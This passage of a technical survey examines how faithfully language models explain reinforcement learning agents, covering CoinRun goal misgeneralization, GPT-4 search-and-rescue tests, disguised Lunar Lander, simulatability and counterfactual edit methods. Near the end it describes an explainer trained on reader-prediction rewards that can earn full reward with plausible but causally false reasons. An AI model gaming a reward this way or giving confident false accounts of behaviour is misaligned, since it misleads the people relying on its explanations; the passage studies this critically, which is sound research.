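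Running the policy in new states makes it much easier to tell competing explanations apart. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right, but the training levels also ended in a wall, so they might have been heading for that. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right, which rules out the wall as its destination.

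Theory supports this approach. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity. It regards the first as superficial because changes such as doubling every reward never affect what the agent should do. The second is the kind in the corridor example, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. The paper's algorithms remove this second kind by choosing which environments to observe the agent in next, and in a simple maze they did much better than relying on a single environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their choices. It proves that observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments,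 or with two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Both results need an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that without one, an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its goal. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Suppose an agent steps towards the coin wherever we put it. It could want the coin and always choose the best move, or want to avoid the coin and always choose the worst. No query can separate these two accounts, because they predict the same action in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler account doesn't help either, because the two are about equally simple.

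The argument was about human preferences, but it applies to any policy. It is less worrying here than the CoinRun result, because someone who only needs to know what the agent will do loses nothing by choosing the wrong explanation, and few people would take seriously the idea that an agent is trying to avoid coins and consistently failing. Still, any claim about what an agent "wants" rests partly on an assumption that the agent is reasonably competent.

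The weights contain all the information about how the network picks a move, but someone has to interpret them. Studies of network internals try to do this, though looking at the wrong part can mislead. The CoinRun networks had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used only to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. Anyone who explained the agent from its critic would have concluded that it was trying to get to the wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

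### How errors add up

So far the explainer has described its evidence correctly. In practice, each stage between the agent and the text can add mistakes. Suppose a surrogate tree picks the agent's action in 90% of the states that the agent visits, and the language model describes the tree correctly in 90% of them. In the worst case the two sets of failures don't overlap, so both stages are right in at least

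1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8

of those states. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 81%, and if they coincided completely, it would be 90%. A third stage with the same error rate would lower the guarantee to 70%.

An average like this is weak evidence about the states people care about most. Suppose the agent visits 1,000 states, and in 20 of them a ghost is about to catch it. Up to 200 states could have a faulty explanation, and these could include all 20 dangerous ones. This would not be surprising, because rare states contribute few examples to the tree's training data.

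Zhang and colleagues' system withholds explanations when the tree and the agent disagree, so it would explain 900 of the 1,000 moves and describe the tree correctly in at least 800 of those 900 (89%). But the 20 dangerous moves could be among the 100 it leaves unexplained.

The 80% guarantee also covers only visited states in which the tree chose the same action as the agent and the text described the tree. Even in those states, the tree may have chosen the action on a different basis from the agent. In the corridor, a tree that always chooses "right" matches the coin-seeking agent in 100% of visited states but is wrong in 10 of the 20 possible arrangements. DAgger would not fix this, because neither the tree nor the agent can move the coin.

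### Whether it matters

Zhang and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. Skalse and colleagues make a similar but more exact point about rewards, that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. For someone watching a CoinRun agent play levels like those it trained on, the explanation "it seeks the coin" is useful even though it is false, because it predicts where the agent will go.

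For a designer who is about to move the coins, the same sentence is worse than no explanation. Skalse and colleagues prove that if someone infers a reward in one environment and uses it in another where actions have different effects, the inferred reward can be practically anything wherever the effects differ. This is a worst case, because the proof relies on rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. But it shows where the usefulness reply fails. An explanation can be useful in familiar conditions and useless in new ones, and the reader usually can't tell where the familiar conditions end. An explainer could at least state those conditions, for example by adding that the coin was at the right-hand end in every game it was given.

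For some agents, it does seem necessary to judge explanations by degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed at random in a region in the top right corner of a maze. With larger regions, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. For an agent trained with a medium-sized region, "it looks for the cheese" and "it heads for the corner" are both partly right.

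A degree still has to be measured over some set of states, and the choice of set can determine the result. The corridor agent always goes right. The description "it seeks the coin" predicts its move correctly in all 4 recorded arrangements but in only 10 of the 20 possible ones. The description therefore scores 100% on the first set and 50% on the second, and the 50% score can't be calculated from a log, which covers only the recorded arrangements.

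In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore recommends using models that people can read from the start.

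The corridor example supports her advice. If the policy were a readable rule such as "step right until the game ends", anyone could see, even before the coin moved, that the coin plays no part in it. Her advice also makes it hard to see why anyone would keep the agent when a surrogate tree matches its every action, as in one version of search and rescue. In Pac-Man, where the match was poorer, replacing the agent with the tree could reduce performance a lot, but the explanations are also less reliable there. Her advice is hardest to follow for agents that work from images, as the CoinRun agents did. Zhang and colleagues' trees can't take images as input either, so their method doesn't yet offer an alternative for those agents.

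## Experiments on whether the model describes this agent or a typical one

A language model that fills gaps in the record with typical behaviour will still describe typical agents correctly, so tests on those agents can't reveal that it is doing this. Testers need an agent that behaves unusually, for reasons they know. Zhang and colleagues used hand-written search-and-rescue agents, which make such a test possible.

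### Agents with known strategies

The agents follow one of three scripts. Rescue agents clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. Search agents explore all 20 rooms before going back to clear rubble and treat victims. Fixed agents walk a set route and ignore both. The script is the agent's whole decision procedure, so a grader can compare the model's stated reason for a move with the rule that produced it.

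GPT-4 explained the agents' moves from three kinds of prompt. Each contained the rules of the game, some worked examples and the move to be explained. The first also contained the decision path from the surrogate tree. The second added the current state and a sample of state-action pairs, which are other states and what the agent did in them. The third added only the current state, so it contained no evidence about how this agent usually behaves.

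A domain expert graded 20 explanations for each combination of agent, type of state and prompt. The expert checked whether each explanation correctly identified the agent's strategy (searching or rescuing) and its goal (the room it was heading for). The agent's later moves revealed the true goal. For example, if an explanation described the engineer as heading for rubble in one room, but the engineer went on to clear rubble in another, the strategy was right and the goal was wrong.

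The states came in three types. In long-term states the agent is still more than one step from its goal, and in short-term states it gets there on the next step. In ambiguous states, Search and Rescue agents would make the same move now but different moves next. Zhang and colleagues designed the game to produce such states. The percentages of correct explanations were:

| Agent and type of state | Decision path: strategy / goal | State-action pairs: strategy / goal | No behavioural data: strategy / goal |
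|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 25 / 25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 | 90 / 95 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 / 85 | 60 / 75 | 70 / 75 |
| Search, long-term | 90 / 25 | 40 / 5 | 20 / 15 |
| Search, short-term | 100 / 70 | 70 / 95 | 40 / 90 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fixed | 80 / none | 5 / none | 0 / none |

The most striking result is in the row for ambiguous Search states, where GPT-4 named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases with the decision path and in none with either of the other prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, even with samples of 20. If the true success rate with the pairs were 14%, 20 failures in 20 cases would happen only about one time in 20.

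Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency, mentioned earlier, to assume a rescuer. The results for ambiguous Rescue states fit this explanation, since the same two prompts did fairly well there. Averaged over the two ambiguous rows, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly 90% of the time with the path, 30% with the pairs and 35% with no data. Random guessing between the two strategies would give 50%. The pairs didn't help GPT-4 tell the strategies apart, even though they came from the agent it was explaining. Testing only Rescue agents would have made the pairs seem reasonably effective, because GPT-4 scored 60% with them there.

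GPT-4's predictions suggest that its explanations were wrong, not just vague. After GPT-4 had explained each agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues asked it to predict the agent's next move. In ambiguous Search states, it was right 5% of the time when given the pairs and 30% of the time with no data. These states are designed so that a rescuing agent's next move is the wrong answer, so a model that treats the agent as a rescuer will nearly always be wrong.

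Without data, no explainer could have known which strategy the agent was using. The best available answer was that the move fitted both, so picking one was a mistake.

The tendency to expect a rescuer doesn't explain the whole table, though. In long-term Rescue states, GPT-4 with no data named the strategy only 25% of the time, whereas a model that always assumed the agent was rescuing would have scored close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this figure. Perhaps GPT-4 often named no strategy when the goal was far away, or pointed to a nearer unexplored room.

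### The right strategy and the wrong room

The path prompt did best in most of the table. Zhang and colleagues report only one category as an exception, long-term Rescue, where the gap in naming the strategy was one explanation out of 20. They overlook a larger exception in short-term Search states, where GPT-4 named the goal 70% of the time with the path, 95% with the pairs and 90% with no data.

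The path was also weak on goals in the other Search states, at 25% and 35%. This is probably because a decision tree only has to choose a move. It can choose "east" without identifying which of several unexplored rooms to the east the agent is heading for, so the path may not show which room it is. Rubble is usually in fewer rooms, which could be why the path did better on goals with Rescue agents. Users would therefore get explanations of Search agents that correctly describe the agent as exploring but usually name the wrong room.

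The Fixed agent has no goal, but GPT-4 again expected a rescuer. It recognised that the agent was following a set route in 80% of cases when given the path, 5% when given the pairs and none when given no data. Yet it predicted the agent's next move correctly 65% of the time with the pairs, according to the results table (the text next to it gives 60%), and only 40% with the path. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had picked up the agent's north-south pattern from the sample and worked out that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north, so it predicted the moves well even though it gave a false reason for them. With the path, GPT-4 could tell that the agent was ignoring rubble and victims, but had too little information about where it would go next.

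### Other differences between the prompts

The decision path may not account for all of this, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The path prompt described the features in sentences, while the other two coded the rooms as ones and zeros. For search and rescue, the path prompt also warned GPT-4 that the agent might not be making the best decisions. That warning, which the other two prompts lacked as published, would have been a useful hint about an agent that walks past rubble.

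The worked examples may have done more harm. A human expert wrote their explanations without knowing which script the agent was following. One example in the pairs and no-data prompts is labelled as coming from a Search agent. Three rooms are still unexplored, and the engineer moves north, which brings it closer both to two of those rooms' neighbours and to a room with rubble. The expert wrote that the engineer was probably heading for the nearest rubble, but a Search agent wouldn't do that until it had explored every room. If the label is right, the prompts contained an example of the same mistake that GPT-4 went on to make.

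However, the example in the path prompt also attributes a Search engineer's move to rubble, yet GPT-4 still recognised ambiguous Search agents 90% of the time with that prompt. This makes the path result more impressive and suggests that the examples alone don't account for the zeros.

The tree also had more evidence than GPT-4. It learned from whole games, whereas Zhang and colleagues could fit only five state-action pairs into the prompt in the first version of the experiment. Suppose a Search agent ignores visible rubble on one move in ten. A random sample of five moves would include at least one such move only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), but a sample of 50 would do so 99.5% of the time. Some of GPT-4's failures were therefore probably unavoidable. But on these invented numbers, GPT-4 also overlooked some pairs that should have revealed the agent's behaviour.

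The comparison shows that a language model can describe an unusual agent correctly when its prompt contains concentrated evidence about that agent. It doesn't show that decision paths are better than logs regardless of the logs' length. The tree had also identified much of the strategy before GPT-4 was involved, by learning to test for unexplored rooms and not for rubble.

The main limitation is that the experiments used scripts rather than trained networks. The scripts use the same concepts that the tree tests, such as whether a room is explored, which made their behaviour easy for the tree to capture. A trained network might switch strategy halfway through a game or respond to something that none of the features covers, so the 90% is probably close to a best case. This limitation matters less for the finding about expectations, because a model that can't recognise a simple, consistent strategy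 from a few samples is unlikely to recognise a messier one.

### True statements about the wrong agent

Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which included false facts and faulty reasoning. Across the seven groups of states, the rate ranged from 0% to 15% with the path and from 12% to 60% with no data. The rate was sometimes higher with the pairs than with no data. For the Fixed agent, it was 5% with the path, 30% with no data and 57% with the pairs. When GPT-4 then predicted the next move, the pairs led to more hallucinations than no data in at least five of the seven groups.

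The same pattern had appeared in the first version of the experiment, which used only 30 explanations, ten for each script. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 makes more cautious claims when it has no evidence about the agent, so its explanations contain fewer errors but are less useful. A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that GPT-4 misread some of the 500 ones and zeros that five sample states add to the prompt, or attributed facts from a sample state to the current one.

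A low hallucination rate does not show that the explanations describe the right agent. In ambiguous Search states with no data, the rate was 22%, although GPT-4 never named the right strategy. Most of those explanations must have described the rooms accurately but misidentified the agent's strategy. Checking them against a map would not have revealed the error. People might have missed it too, since Zhang and colleagues noticed that their human participants also often expected a rescuing agent.

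Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between hallucination rates and how well GPT-4 predicted the next move. But they had so few groups to compare that they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Lunar Lander without its name

Researchers can expose an explainer's expectations either by making the agent unusual or by hiding the environment so that the explainer doesn't know what to expect. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) hid the environment in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, using agents that had learned by trial and error.

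The researchers trained deep Q-networks on two standard tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and sometimes slips sideways. In Lunar Lander, it must land a spacecraft between two markers without tipping over. They collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander, all with different final states. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one, which gave 546 explanations. For Frozen Lake, the prompt showed the last move on a map. For Lunar Lander, it listed the last 50 steps, with the action, the reward and eight numbers for the craft's position, speed, tilt and leg contact.

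The disguised version omitted the name "Lunar Lander" and reversed the state vector. The three models explained the 44 crashes again, adding 132 explanations. GPT-5 scored every explanation on six qualities, including correctness, which it judged against a human-written one.

With the name hidden, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. But the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored at least as well as before on the other five qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying on memorised knowledge of the game and DeepSeek-R1 working more directly from the record.

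The pattern has other possible causes, some of which come from the disguise. The published description of the disguise mentions only the game's name and the order of the numbers. If labels such as "fire main engine" stayed in the prompt, a language model could still have guessed the game. If the labels were removed too, the prompt lacked information that any explainer needs. An engineer who didn't know which number was the craft's vertical speed would also make more mistakes, because that background knowledge is needed to read the record. A fall in correctness therefore doesn't show that the model had been reciting a remembered answer. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues accept that the disguise was weak and may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge.

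A second difficulty is that the remembered answer is often true. Crashes in Lunar Lander usually come from too much speed or tilt. In the example that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues give, the craft ends up about 118 degrees from upright, so "it tipped over" would be correct whether or not the language model had used the numbers. This experiment has no equivalent of the ambiguous Search states, which were designed so that the expected answer is wrong.

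The models also had to answer a different question, namely why the agent failed. "It hit the ground at a steep angle" can be a complete answer without any claim about why the network fired a particular engine. Correctness here therefore mostly means describing the environment and the agent's actions accurately.

The scoring is also uncertain because GPT-5 may favour its own explanations. This would matter when comparing it with the other two models, but less when comparing its scores with and without the disguise. In the second comparison, an explanation written without the game's vocabulary might give "the fourth value" as the cause where the reference explanation gives vertical speed. A judge could mark it down even though both mean the same thing.

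One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call this a plausibility check because no second person did the same. They describe the effects of the disguise as relatively modest and report no significance tests. With 44 crashes, DeepSeek-R1's improvement in particular could be due to chance.

### What a longer prompt adds

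The long prompts included the environment's official documentation. Answers to them scored lower than answers to the short prompts on all six qualities, averaged over the three models. The large gaps were in conciseness and in following the instructions, which asked for a short, precise analysis. The models tended to give long answers to long prompts. Correctness changed much less. Llama 3.2's median correctness score rose with the documentation, while those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell.

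Documentation describes the task, not the agent, so there was little reason to expect it to reveal why an agent acts as it does. A longer record of the agent's behaviour might. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* tested this by having GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models predict agents' moves from histories of different lengths. Longer histories generally helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, and a very long history could make the larger Llama model's predictions worse. Removing the task description also lowered accuracy, and in most tasks so did removing the numbers that marked each step.

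These models dated from 2024 at the latest, and newer ones probably handle long inputs better. The two studies are compatible. A brief description of the task seems to help a language model interpret the numbers, but adding the full manual did not consistently improve correctness.

### A stronger disguise

Planning researchers have disguised tasks more thoroughly. A planning task gives a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and a program can check whether a proposed plan reaches the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on 360 such tasks, both with the original names and with the name of every action, object and relation replaced by a random string. With the random strings, the number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.7%), from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 (25.9%)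 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 (40.8%).

Although these figures measure planning rather than explanation, they are relevant to the Lunar Lander result. DeepSeek-R1 was the model whose correctness rose when the name was removed, yet in planning it depended on familiar names the most of these three. This makes it harder to believe that DeepSeek-R1 is unusually good at working from the record alone.

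Random names don't hide everything. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight types of task, such as a box-pushing puzzle, from their structure. It didn't need to recognise a task to do well, since it lost only seven tasks in total on the other four types. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received only sequences of actions and observations, without names, descriptions or rewards. It recovered the basic structure of all seven environments. Several were well-known public test environments, so recognition may have helped there too.

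A disguise for Lunar Lander would therefore have to change the game as well as the words. It could work like this:

1. Replace the names of the actions and measurements with random strings, shuffle their order and rescale the numbers.
2. State the rules using the same strings, so that the disguised prompt contains as much information as the plain one.
3. Change a rule so that the usual explanation is false. For example, let the craft land safely at any speed but break if its left leg touches down first.
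4. Collect failures in which the craft came down fast and landed on its left leg.
5. Have the language model explain each failure twice, once with the familiar names and once with the random strings, and state the changed rule both times.
6. Ask the language model afterwards which game it thinks this is, and report the cases it recognised separately.

An explainer that works from the record and the rules would identify the left leg as the cause in both versions, while one that relies on memory would tend to identify the speed when the familiar names are present and should do better when they are removed. A rise in correctness in this test would be good evidence that the names had been misleading the model, whereas a fall under the original disguise is hard to interpret.

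This experiment would still test whether the model can tell why the craft broke. To test whether it can tell why the agent flew the craft that way, the researchers would need scripted pilots, such as one that steers by speed and one that steers by tilt, and moments when both pilots fire the same engine.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with newer models. Zhang and colleagues published the search-and-rescue figures in 2025, but the same numbers appear in their November 2023 paper, where the strategies are called Explore and Exploit. The figures therefore reflect GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

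A current model may do better with the state-action pairs. Some models now accept prompts of a million tokens, enough for over 2,000 states at 440 tokens each, and 2,000 moves by a Search agent should include plenty in which it ignores rubble. Gemini also did only slightly worse on the renamed planning tasks, which suggests that some newer models depend less on familiar words.

In the ambiguous states with no behavioural data, a more capable model has no more information than GPT-4 had. It could improve only by answering that the move fits both strategies, but it would get no credit for that under the original grading, which was based on whether the explanation named the right strategy. A repeat of the experiment should score that answer separately. It would need only about 400 explanations, and Zhang and colleagues have published most of the wording of their prompts.

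## Tests that use the explanation to predict or reproduce actions

Unlike the agent in the search-and-rescue experiment, a trained network has no known script that an expert could check an explanation against, but anyone who can run it can see what it does. Researchers therefore often test an explanation by asking a person or another language model to predict the agent's actions from it, or by turning it into a program that acts in the agent's place. Both tests mainly measure behavioural fidelity.

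### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Simulatability is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the agent's actions. A high score means little by itself, because the reader might have predicted the actions anyway. GPT-4 predicted 65% of the Fixed agent's next moves from sample pairs while giving a false reason for them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions, therefore has the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. What counts is the gain:

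gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a reader who knows Pac-Man but not the agent playing it sees 100 junctions and has to say which of two directions Pac-Man took at each. The reader gets 60 right. Then each junction comes with an explanation, such as "Pac-Man turned left to avoid the ghost", and the reader gets all 100 right, which is the largest possible gain. The explanations would have produced the same 40-point gain even if their reasons were wrong, because the reader only needs the direction each one states.

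This problem is called leakage. Deleting the word "left" solves only part of it, because "there was a ghost on the right" also reveals the move. It is safer to have the reader predict the move in a state that the explanation was not written for. Suppose we remove the ghost from each of the 100 junctions and run the policy again, and the agent now goes the other way at 70 of them. The reader sees the original junction, the original move and the altered junction. Without an explanation, the reader predicts the new move correctly at 55 junctions. A reader who believes that the ghost was the reason will predict a change every time and be right at 70, which is 15 more, while the explanation about Tuesday does not improve the reader's predictions.

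Even those 15 points overstate the quality of an explainer that blames the ghost every time, because removing the ghost made no difference at 30 junctions. An explainer that blamed the ghost only at the other 70 could raise the reader's score to 100, a gain of 45. The test also needs edits that should not change the action, such as removing a pellet far behind Pac-Man. Otherwise a reader who always predicts a change will score well.

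Another way to avoid leakage is to ask for a prediction of a later move, but this works only if the agent is likely to act differently by then. In a long corridor, a reader told only that Pac-Man went left can also predict the next five moves.

A reader can also mistakenly predict the best move instead of the agent's move. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly instructs readers who predict a language model's answers not to assume that those answers will be correct, because the model makes errors even on questions that look easy.

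### Explanations that reach beyond one case

Tests on altered inputs are called tests of counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

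They score an explanation on precision and generality. Precision is how often the model does what the explanation led the reader to expect. Generality is the variety of inputs the explanation applies to, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity. Scoring precision alone would favour narrow explanations. In Pac-Man, "It avoids ghosts" covers many states and will be wrong in some, while "It avoids a ghost three cells to the right when the last pellet is in the bottom corner" may never be wrong but is rarely useful because it covers so few states.

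Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo explain its own news summaries and its own replies to medical questions. In the human evaluation, precision was 0.81 or 0.89 for the summaries, depending on the prompting method, and 0.51 or 0.59 for the medical replies. Generality was also lower for the medical explanations, at 0.20 and 0.26, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for the news explanations. Because the model was explaining its own outputs, these scores are weak evidence of how well a model can explain another system's behaviour. The scores also have no baseline. Most news summaries mention the main event, so an explanation like "the summary should include the key event" would be right about nearly any summariser, but a reader could have predicted this without the explanation.

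### CHIVE

Thinking up good edits by hand is slow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate it for the behaviour of language models with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model read the responses and flag behaviour that seems unexpected.
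3. Have an investigator, also a language model, edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made this error in 1 of 30 responses. The investigator concluded that the original parameter names had caused the error.

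Karvonen and colleagues expect many such conclusions to be partly wrong, so they grade only on the measured effects of the edits. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the frequency by 15 points or less. They drop the cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

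A predictor then reads the original exchange and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the exchange alone, so a capable reader can often tell true claims from false ones without an explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues used this baseline to test three tools that read a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and report on them to the predictor. None of the tools helped. Opus scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them. That tool's output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The tools were all read-only and the networks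 were language models, so this is weak evidence about game-playing agents, but it is a reason to doubt that adding activations to an explainer's prompt would by itself make the explanations more predictive.

The same data can train a model to predict how edits will change its own behaviour. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model came within 0.03 of the Opus baseline. A different model of the same size, trained on the same data, predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the first had special insight into itself. This is mildly encouraging for using a separate model as the explainer. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on the reader, and a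 study that uses a weak reader can make an explainer look better than it is.

CHIVE should be easier to run on a reinforcement learning agent in some respects. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, one run per edit is enough, whereas a language model needs 30. AXIS, the system that experiments on simulated cars, already uses a language model to choose the edits. It uses all the results to write the explanation, but it could keep some back to grade the explanation.

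An edit can change two things at once. For example, removing a ghost that hides a pellet also reveals the pellet. Karvonen and colleagues use a language model to flag such edits, and they discard about a tenth of the claims for this reason. They also keep only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause, so their scores don't cover behaviour without one.

### Predicting an agent from its history

If a language model cannot predict an agent's behaviour, its explanations are unlikely to help anyone else predict it. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models could make such predictions in 2024, before most of the methods above existed. They recorded about 2,000 steps by agents in seven tasks, including three for a robot arm and MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.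 They gave Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 part of the record and asked them to fill in a missing piece. The missing piece was the agent's next action, the action that led from one given state to the next, the state that an action produced or the state before it.

Only the first of these is about the agent. Anyone who knows the car's speed and position before and after a step can use simple physics to work out which way the engine pushed, regardless of what was controlling the car.

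In MountainCar, the models predicted the next action more accurately than random guessing, which would be right one time in three. Repeating the previous action would probably also beat guessing, because the car usually pushes the same way for many steps as it rocks back and forth. Accuracy fell in tasks with more complicated states and actions.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the answer format. In Pendulum, where the action is a continuous force, GPT-3.5 was right in up to 56.82% of cases when it gave a number but in only 39.19% when it named the range it fell into. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 47.73% and 10.87%. The agent was the same in both versions, so part of the score must reflect the model's skill with numbers.

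Lu and colleagues also showed the models a proposed next action in MountainCar, which was sometimes the agent's real one, and asked whether it was right. They graded 50 such judgements automatically, by comparing each with what the agent did, and manually, by having a person decide whether the judgement was correct regardless of the agent's move.

| Model | Agrees with the agent's action | Correct according to a person |
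|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 67% |

With 50 judgements, the small gaps between GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama could be chance. Lu and colleagues take the similar ranking as support for the automatic grading. They explain that the two columns differ because the agent sometimes acts illogically and the person marked those actions wrong. The first column therefore tests knowledge of this agent, while the second tests knowledge of sensible driving. A model that had learned the agent's odd habits would lose marks in the second column for using that knowledge.

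In its written reasoning over the 50 steps, Llama 3 8B made 30 errors about the task and 25 in mathematics, compared with 9 and 2 for GPT-3.5. Current models would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

No model read another model's explanation, so this experiment measured what an explainer might know but not what its explanations convey. Later studies distinguish the two by adding a separate reader, a baseline without an explanation, and altered inputs. Some researchers have also used the reader's predictions to train the explainer.

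### Rewarding the explainer when the reader guesses right

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues train an explainer on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The explainer, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, receives one unit's position and health over four consecutive time steps, those of the units around it, and the unit's actions, with the last one left blank. It writes an explanation and earns a reward if a reader could infer the missing action from the text.

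The reward comes sentence by sentence. If p₀ is the probability that the reader gives the true action before any explanation, and pₖ is the probability after the first k sentences, then sentence k earns

rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₋₁

In an example where the unit moved east, the reader initially gives that move a probability of 0.20. A sentence about the unit's health raises the probability to 0.25, one about enemies gathering to the east raises it to 0.70, and a last sentence raises it to 0.75. The explainer receives rewards of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 for these increases. It also receives a separate reward at the end if the reader's final prediction is correct.

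Hiring people to read thousands of training examples would be too expensive, so Yang and colleagues use three small language models as proxies. The proxies often pick the wrong action even when the explanation is good. The rewards therefore come from a separate model, trained only on examples in which a proxy picked the true action. This model is a rectified flow, a type of generative model that turns random noise into a sample by moving it along nearly straight paths. Given the situation and the explanation, it produces a list of scores, one for each possible action. The reward is based on the true action's average score over several random starting points.

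The flow is meant to recognise good explanations that the proxies got wrong. To test this, Yang and colleagues took explanations that the proxies had failed on and had another language model, o1-mini, sort them into good and bad. The flow gave the true decision the highest score for about 80% of the good explanations and only about 5% of the bad ones.

To measure the result, they counted how often GPT-4o, which had not supplied any of the rewards, inferred the action from the explanation:

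| Explainer | StarCraft actions inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, without training for this task | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example explanations | 58.2% |
| Rewards straight from the proxies | 64.0% |
| DPO, trained on preferred and rejected explanations | 71.3% |
| KTO, trained on the same kind of data | 72.1% |
| ReFT, a method for training step-by-step reasoning | 72.2% |
| Rewards from the flow | 76.4% |

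The flow added 12.4 points to the proxies' own rewards, so it was useful in practice, but the theory behind it is less convincing. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the flow's rewards can be from those that people would give, assuming that the proxies' errors are random noise of a known form. Their proof sets the distance between the human rewards and the noisy proxy rewards to zero, but the next lemma gives it as √|A| σ, where |A| is the number of actions and σ is the size of the noise. These agree only if there is no noise. When the distance is put back into the proof, the limit is no better than without a flow. Errors shared by all the proxies, such as a common expectation about how units behave, would also not average out like random noise.

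A higher score may not mean that the explanation describes what influenced the network. Hiding the action stops the explainer from copying it, but the explainer can still guess it and write the guess down. In the paper's example, the explainer writes that "EAST offers the best alignment for coordinated attacks". When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with every explicit mention of the action masked, the score fell only from 76.4% to 74.3%, and they found that the action was usually still clear from the rest of the text. The explainer was therefore not relying on one word, but "the enemies are all on the right" suggests a move to the right whether or not the enemies' position affected the network's choice.

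The corridor agent always steps right, wherever the coin is. If an explainer writes "the coin is further along to the right", every reader will predict the correct action in every recorded game. The explainer earns the full reward even though the coin has no effect on the agent's choice, and further training on the same games will reinforce the explanation. Placing the coin behind the agent would reveal the mistake, but the reported tests used held-out games of the same kind as the training games, not states altered to distinguish between possible reasons.

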